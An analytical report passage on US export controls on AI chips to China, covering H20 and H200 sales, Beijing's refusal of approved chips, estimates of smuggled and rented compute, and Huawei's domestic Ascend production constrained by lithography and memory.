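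But a shortage doesn't show how much more these companies would have bought. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue grew almost eightfold over the two years in which Chinese spending grew fourfold. Some of that difference must be due to the H20's price per unit of arithmetic, and some may be due to Chinese companies' weaker finances. The Chinese AI industry has been struggling to make a profit, according to the Wall Street Journal report. There is no clean way to separate the two causes, because no Chinese company has had free access to Nvidia's best chips since 2022.

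The low case hardly depends on how much more Chinese companies would have spent without the rules. It assumes that while the H20 was on sale, they would have spent the same money on better chips. The nearly $12 billion they spent on H20s in 2024 would have bought about 417,000 H100s at that year's average price, but they got only 144,000 H100e. So in 2024 the rules kept about 270,000 H100e out of China, even if its companies would have spent no more without them. For the whole period, a figure between the low and middle cases seems most likely. It is hard to believe that unrestricted access to the H100 and B200 would have left Chinese spending unchanged, or that Chinese companies would have matched the American boom in full.

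### The end of H20 sales

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20. Nvidia had sold about 362,000 of them in the first three months of the year, more than in any earlier quarter. It sold about 153,000 in the second quarter and 17,000 in the third.

This stop reduced Chinese companies' arithmetic capacity much less than the limits already in place. If sales had continued at their early 2025 pace until late October, the companies would have received about 100,000 more H100e, a small part of the shortfall of nearly 1.2 million for those ten months. The stop affected inference more, because by the same calculation the companies missed out on more than 650,000 chips with fast memory.

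After the United States approved H20 sales again in August 2025, Kress told investors that Nvidia could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the coming quarter if geopolitical issues receded, but the company left these sales out of its forecast (Fortune, 2025). At 2025 prices, $5 billion would have bought about 440,000 H20s, or 66,000 H100e. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s that quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

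This time much of the resistance came from Beijing. Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another scaled-down Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The think tank also says Washington had approved only limited quantities of the H20, so China wasn't responsible for all the lost sales.

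McGuire thought the Chinese ban was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get the United States to approve better chips. This was a sensible guess in December 2025, and it became testable in 2026, when the United States approved a better chip.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so each counts as one H100e, and it has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The United States decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and a rule released on January 15, 2026 put that decision into effect. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed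 half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers had to follow export-compliance procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Buying the maximum would have given them 750,000 H100e in total, far more than all the AI chips Chinese companies had legally bought from abroad since 2020. But Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which draws on Reuters.

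President Trump told reporters that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. His trade representative and commerce secretary gave the same explanation. All three had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Nvidia's experience fits their account. Chinese customers who had placed orders early in the year later told the company that they could not complete them. Jensen Huang then told shareholders that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country", according to AP.

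Beijing's reasons for its decision are not entirely clear. It wanted to steer business towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Engadget also reports a worry that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since they have to pass through the United States before they reach China. Reuters traces the guidance to changes on the American side but could not say what they were.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped. Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17 without explaining it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia's August forecast for the October quarter had assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing products to China.

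At about $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s. The real number is probably lower, because Nvidia did not break the figure down by product and the 25 percent charge may have raised the price. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the previous quarter, so the Chinese sales were worth less than 3 percent of that amount.

Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong alone had more computing power than all the chips China bought legally from 2020 to April 2025.

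Part of the 2026 shortfall is China's own choice, because Beijing refused chips that the United States had approved for sale. The United States eventually approved nearly 900,000 chips, according to the Wall Street Journal report. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026, so 900,000 would be a little under 3 percent. If China's share without any controls would have been 19 percent, Beijing's refusal explains about a seventh of the gap. The American ban on newer and faster chips explains most of the rest.

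That may understate Beijing's role, because Washington might have approved many more H200s if the first orders had gone through. If Chinese companies could have bought the full 3 million in McGuire's scenario, Beijing's refusal would explain nearly half of the gap.

The refusal also counts against McGuire's explanation that Beijing had blocked the H20 only to get a better chip, because it would then have let the H200 in. His other explanation, that Beijing might not appreciate how far domestic production falls short of demand, now looks more plausible. Beijing may also have understood the shortfall and accepted it. Washington had repeatedly changed which chips it would allow over four years, so Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that H200 sales would last, and the controls themselves probably contributed to the refusal. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China,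 told the Wall Street Journal that China believes it cannot depend on "the democratic world's technologies".

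## How much restricted computing power did Chinese firms get anyway?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved about 660,000 H100e of restricted chips into China. In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies were also legally renting perhaps a million H100e in data centres abroad. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

Smuggling and foreign data centres together provided about 1.7 million H100e, the same as the middle estimate of the shortfall in legal purchases up to October 2025. But that shortfall was growing by about 120,000 H100e a month in 2025, and at that pace it would have reached 2.4 million by April 2026. On these central estimates, the two routes had replaced about 70 percent of the larger shortfall. The true share may be lower, because companies with many foreign users, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, would have used some foreign data centres even without the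 controls. Newer evidence on smuggling suggests the share may be higher.

### From documented cases to an estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It starts from a list of cases reported in indictments and press investigations that together cover about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

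In the larger case, US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The prosecutors explicitly said only that $510 million worth had reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000, equivalent to 111,000 H100e, as possibly diverted. Indonesian police later found rows of empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, but this doesn't show where the chips went. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

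The documented total includes chips that may never have reached China and omits undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI adjusts for both. In a simplified version of its calculation, if three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the documented total falls from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's middle assumptions are that 80 percent of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate, and that they have found about a quarter of all smuggling.

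190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI estimates the amount with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range and records the result. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is little better than an informed guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its range is 10 to 80 percent, though a note in the same report gives 60 percent as the upper end. In the simplified calculation, a 10 percent detection rate gives 1.5 million H100e and an 80 percent rate gives 190,000.

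A second estimate starts from the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is not a crime. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also allows for chips that buyers brought in without using a seller. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because reporters learned roughly how many sellers there were but much less about how many chips each sold.

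Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the documented cases, and gets 660,000 H100e with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end of this range is higher than in either simulation alone. That is reasonable if the errors in the two methods are mostly independent, but the methods share some cases and some assumptions about which chips smugglers carried, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

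### How the estimates compare

The first serious estimate of chip smuggling came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity and 6 percent of the inference capacity that China acquired that year. As a partial check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers mentioned implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

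ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The table gives medians in thousands, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136 | 103 (13–599) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169 | 159 (64–419) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216 | 312 (176–565) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280 | 480 (189–1,289) |
| ChinaTalk | Total to end of 2025 | 378 | 452 (194–1,345) |
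| Epoch AI | Total to end of 2025 | 466 | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in total computing power, because the researchers disagree about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumes more of them were H100s. ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as equivalent to one H100, although CNAS had assumed about a third of them were much slower A100s.

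The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS model closely. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

### What one indictment changed

ChinaTalk's simulation had a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro charges and 312,000, or 30 percent more, after ChinaTalk added the case. The estimate rose because prosecutors had made one more case public, not because more chips had reached China, so it depends heavily on what investigators happen to find and when they announce it.

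ChinaTalk raised the simulation's lower bound, which is reasonable because the total can't be smaller than the known cases. But with this method, a new case can raise the estimate but will hardly ever lower it. A large discovery might mean there is more smuggling than anyone thought, or that investigators have found a larger share of the same amount, in which case the old estimate could still be right.

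In the autumn of 2026, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved around 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Substituting these for Megaspeed's missing chips in the simplified calculation would double the estimate to about 1.2 million H100e. Reuters could not verify the allegation. Even if it is true, doubling the estimate would be a mistake, because a discovery of that size would suggest that investigators had found more than a quarter of the trade.

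The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electrical power they draw. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 2.1 million chips if all were H200s, or 1.5 million if all were B200s. Their computing power would be between 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100e, at least three times Epoch AI's median. Some of the difference could be smuggling in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover. The conversion is also Tom's Hardware's own guess, and there would be far fewer chips if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and the rest of each server.

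In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes an estimate of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI. That is more than four times the 466,000 in Epoch AI's April report, and Fernholz doesn't explain the difference.

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may have had no AI chips in them. But a gap this large on one route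 fits a total of several hundred thousand H100e much better than a few tens of thousands.

The shipments found through seizures and other public records are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips worth a total of $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. Malaysian customs officers have linked seizures worth just over $25 million to one suspected network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

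### Why renting was legal, and where the chips are

The US controls restricted the export of chips, so they did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stayed in Malaysia. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have attached conditions on renting to the licences for chips sent to foreign data centres, but had not used that power. It had even less control over data centres in the United States, because selling a chip to an American company within the country is not an export. The House of Representatives has twice passed bills to extend the controls to renting, but neither has become law. BIS did not restrict rentals outside the United States until November 2026.

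Tan suggests that the US government may have left the route open on purpose. American cloud companies earned money from it, US intelligence agencies might learn something about Chinese AI developers, and the government could still threaten to close it.

Chinese companies used the route more after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Citing the Financial Times, Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the two companies moved some of the training of their latest models to Southeast Asia. In smaller deals, according to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) through a Japanese provider.

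Most of the known capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calculated from Epoch AI's data on large data centres that three Johor sites hold about 94 percent of the foreign computing power linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Johor's real share is probably lower, because a company that rents a few thousand chips in a shared data centre in Japan or Europe is much harder to spot than one that fills a whole building.

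### How much do Chinese companies rent?

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate, which it calls "the mother of all uncertainties", is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up plausible ranges for known projects, the most important being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the sum to allow for unreported rentals.

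King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, counted only the rentals that journalists and companies had disclosed and got a lower figure of 670,000 H100e. King's upper bound of 9 million is roughly what anyone in the world could have rented, not just Chinese firms. Companies that could rent out their chips own about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted the chips that American AI developers use, which left about 11 million, and made further deductions to reach 9 million. King thinks the Chinese total is probably close to the lower bound of 670,000.

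Several later estimates are given as shares of China's computing power. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put the share at about 30 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast about one million H100e for the end of 2026 and 2.8 million for the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the national totals behind that forecast, and the institute's shares in the table are based on those totals.

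| Estimate | Date | H100e rented | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million | more than a third |
| King, reported rentals only | May 2026 | 0.67 million | – |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about a fifth |
| Hutong Research | November 2026 | – | about 30 percent |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 (forecast) | about 1 million | about 22 percent |
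| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 (forecast) | 2.8 million | about 32 percent |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share from rented chips fell from over a third in April to a fifth in November, even though its estimate of rented chips rose slightly, because the total roughly doubled. Part of that increase is real growth over the seven months, and part comes from a new model of China's supply.

The rented share also depends on which chips are counted. ChinaTalk gets one-fifth by comparing rented chips with all of China's AI chips, including many small or slow ones. The share rises to a third when ChinaTalk counts only computing power that companies could use to train the most advanced models. Hutong's 30 percent is close to that narrower measure, but Wang didn't specify in the published remarks which chips the total includes.

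The estimates are also more consistent if ChinaTalk's April figure was too high. ChinaTalk later counted about 700,000 H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites with likely Chinese tenants. If Chinese companies were renting 1.2 million in November, they would have had only about 500,000 at the start of the year and perhaps 750,000 by April, which is close to King's figure. ChinaTalk's April figure may have included clusters that were not yet fully running.

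Smuggled and rented chips can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect that it also sent some into China. Reuters saw records of Megaspeed contracts worth $13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed*. The records don't identify the final users or show that the hardware reached China. An analyst who adds smuggled and rented chips together could easily count some of them twice.

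Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concluded in November that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If rented chips make up about a fifth, smuggled chips would have to make up more than a quarter. Epoch AI's April report estimates the smuggled share at roughly a third, but of a total that excludes rented chips.

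### Are these chips as useful as owned ones?

Computing power measured in H100e is the same whether a company bought the chips, smuggled them or rents them. But training large models also depends on the size of the cluster, and most known sales of smuggled chips were small. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and the largest orders brokers described were for a few thousand. Chips scattered in such lots are fine for inference, research and smaller training runs, but a company can't easily combine them into one huge cluster. The Supermicro case may be an exception, because the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to a single company, according to Tom's Hardware.

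Chinese developers have planned larger clusters. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes documents in which one site in Xinjiang was to have about 80,500 H100s and H200s. Such documents often don't show whether the chips arrived. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* reports that this was true of a 3,072-chip centre in Gansu, even though the builders already had a contract.

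According to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Nvidia argues that diverted servers often don't last long because it gives them no support or software updates. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair the machines. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers aren't too worried about them failing early.

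Rented chips are mostly newer and sit in much larger clusters, with full support from the supplier. Renting is also normal in the industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of leading models don't own the chips they use. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models on rented chips in April, when ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large-scale training because of the signal delay between China and a distant data centre. That doubt seems mistaken, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk's November analysis counts the rented clusters as suitable for the most advanced models.

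Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of leading Chinese models and found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four companies. The United States never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the companies must have rented these chips or used smuggled ones. One of the four is DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it bought before the latest bans, but those can't have been Blackwells.

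Data rules are a more practical obstacle to training abroad. A reader of ChinaTalk's April article pointed out that China restricts the export of its users' data, which a company may want for training. Large amounts of data are also awkward to move. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. The rules matter more for inference, because a company running a chatbot in a foreign data centre would constantly have to send its Chinese users' questions abroad. Chips rented abroad are therefore better suited to training and to serving foreign customers.

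The greatest weakness of rented chips is that the supplier or its government can cut off a Chinese company's access. Many of the contracts run for five to seven years, but that gives little protection if the supplier's government objects. In early November 2026, before BIS issued its rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Owning chips abroad is no easier. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Smuggled chips are harder to lose, because once they are running in China no foreign government or supplier can easily take them back.

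## How much can China make for itself, and how long will the equipment controls hold it back?

Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend, accounts for about four-fifths of the AI computing power that China produces for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. About two-fifths of that computing power depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The equipment controls will probably hold Huawei back until at least 2030, because China can't yet make the most important of the machines it lacks.

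### How an Ascend gets made

Huawei's engineers first design the circuits. The equipment controls don't restrict this step directly, but they limit how many transistors the engineers can use. Huawei lost legal access to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2020, so it now depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

SMIC prints circuits onto silicon wafers using a photographic process called lithography, then cuts each wafer into dies, the rectangles of silicon that do a chip's calculations. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is practically their only maker. The United States and the Netherlands have worked together since 2019 to keep these machines out of China, as Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream*.

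SMIC instead uses older machines, whose deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. DUV can't print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre-class chip in a single exposure, so SMIC splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same spot. Each extra pass takes time and can leave a defect, and a pass misaligned by a few nanometres can ruin the die. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give SMIC's reported yield (the share of dies that work) as below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of chip. The lack of EUV can't fully explain the gap, because TSMC made its own first 7-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's A100, with DUV. SMIC also has less experience and less access to other foreign machines.

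Low yield hurts AI chips more than phone chips because AI dies are much larger. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work. With the same number of defects per square millimetre, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

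Huawei seems to have designed its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, with this in mind. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. On the same assumptions, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent, so each wafer gives about twice as much working silicon. In exchange, Huawei has accepted a slower chip, with half of an H100's arithmetic speed on paper, compared with about three-quarters for the 910C.

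Outside analysts now think China could make data-centre chips by combining smaller dies. In March 2026, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC's newest process, N+3, was good enough for phones but not viable for large data-centre dies. Two months later, it acknowledged in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

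The dies then need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by thinning ordinary memory dies, running vertical wires through them and stacking them eight or more high. The December 2024 controls cover HBM and some of the machines used to make it.

Finally, a packaging company mounts the dies and memory side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent this work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. The controls are also weaker at this step, and most of the tools on Epoch AI's list for bonding dies on top of one another remain unrestricted. JP Morgan estimates, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, that the whole process still takes SMIC and its partners about eight months, compared with about three at TSMC.

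### Why memory is the bottleneck

By late 2025 SMIC could make more dies than Huawei could use. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and calculated that a small part of it would be enough for over a million Ascend dies. They said memory was the limit on Ascend production. Beijing apparently agreed, since in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

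Almost all of China's hopes for HBM rest on CXMT, its largest maker of working memory (DRAM). At the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. They also assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly:

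0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25 percent

So about three-quarters of the silicon CXMT puts into HBM goes to waste. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported similar yields of 20 to 30 percent for CXMT's latest generation of HBM, compared with about 70 percent at the Korean company SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, but no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

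The reason is commercial as well as technical. Ordinary memory is scarce worldwide and more profitable for CXMT than HBM, and each wafer yields more than three times as much of it. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. China's HBM shortage is therefore easier to relieve than its lack of EUV machines, because Beijing could press CXMT to convert more of its production lines. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once it had the tools for the conversion.

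Huawei's 2026 chips use whatever types of memory it can get. The chip counts in the table below are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows each count multiplied by that chip's peak speed, and its total is slightly below Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
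| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells it mainly for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei describes the memory as HBM of its own design and doesn't say who makes it. Epoch AI infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that the memory is closer to the kind used in phones.

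Because of this workaround, Patel and colleagues were wrong to predict in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They expected CXMT to make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 for Chinese HBM. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and half of Huawei's chips now use it. Epoch AI's figure may be too high, since it dates from September 2026 and CXMT was still only sending out samples of its latest HBM in November.

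### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's earlier output made its supply chain look stronger than it was, because TSMC had made a large share of the dies. Huawei ordered them through front companies in 2023 and 2024, and SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* discusses an earlier estimate of over 2 million. One buyer was the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Engineers who took apart a Huawei chip found that its die matched one TSMC had supposedly made for Sophgo. TSMC then stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. TSMC says it complied with the rules, but RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) accuses it of lacking basic due diligence.

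According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the dies were enough for 800,000 single-die Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. RAND estimates that their computing power is equal to that of about 1 million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years, even if a fifth had been lost in packaging. SMIC was certainly making some too, but McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, said we don't know how many. So the figures for 2024 and 2025 show how many chips Huawei could get assembled, and are poor evidence of how many China could manufacture.

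Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States banned its sale to China. Reports of the planned ban appeared in the summer of 2024, which gave buyers months to prepare. Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

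### How many chips does Huawei make?

The best-known low estimate comes from US Commerce Department testimony in June 2025, which put China's output that year at about 200,000 AI chips. Patel and colleagues called this "significantly off the mark". The table lists it alongside later estimates. The percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia, except the Institute for Progress range, which compares Huawei with total US production.

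| Estimate | Year | Chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 2025 | 400,000 | under 3% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | – |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | – |
| McGuire, generous case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | – | 1–2% |
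| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
| McGuire, generous case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

McGuire described the generous case for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but that case is now the central estimate of two research groups. His 2026 figure still looks generous. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because Huawei's share stays in single digits even on Epoch AI's most favourable assumptions.

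The Institute for Progress, in a forecast that Feith cites, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. A B300 does about two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100, so Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. In an earlier analysis from the same institute, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026.

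Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI chips, about $7.5 billion, provides a rough check. At the 910B's price of about $16,000, that would be 470,000 chips, more than double the Commerce Department's figure but well short of 800,000. Large customers presumably pay less, and Huawei also puts Ascends into its own data centres, such as the one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes, both of which would raise the count. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, implies only about 300,000 910Cs for the year. The true number for 2025 could easily lie between the Commerce Department's figure and 800,000.

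All of these comparisons use the chips' specified speeds. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with the 76 percent expected from its specifications.

### The case that Chinese supply is growing fast

Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up 60 percent in a year, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Demand has pushed up the price of its 950PR chip by about 20 percent. Other Chinese chip designers are growing too. Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have passed 10,000 in shipments or orders, according to CSIS.

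China's chipmakers are also expanding their factories. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC plans to make 100,000 wafers a month of 7- and 5-nanometre chips within two years and 500,000 by 2030. CXMT earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the factories it is building or planning could raise its output from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000.

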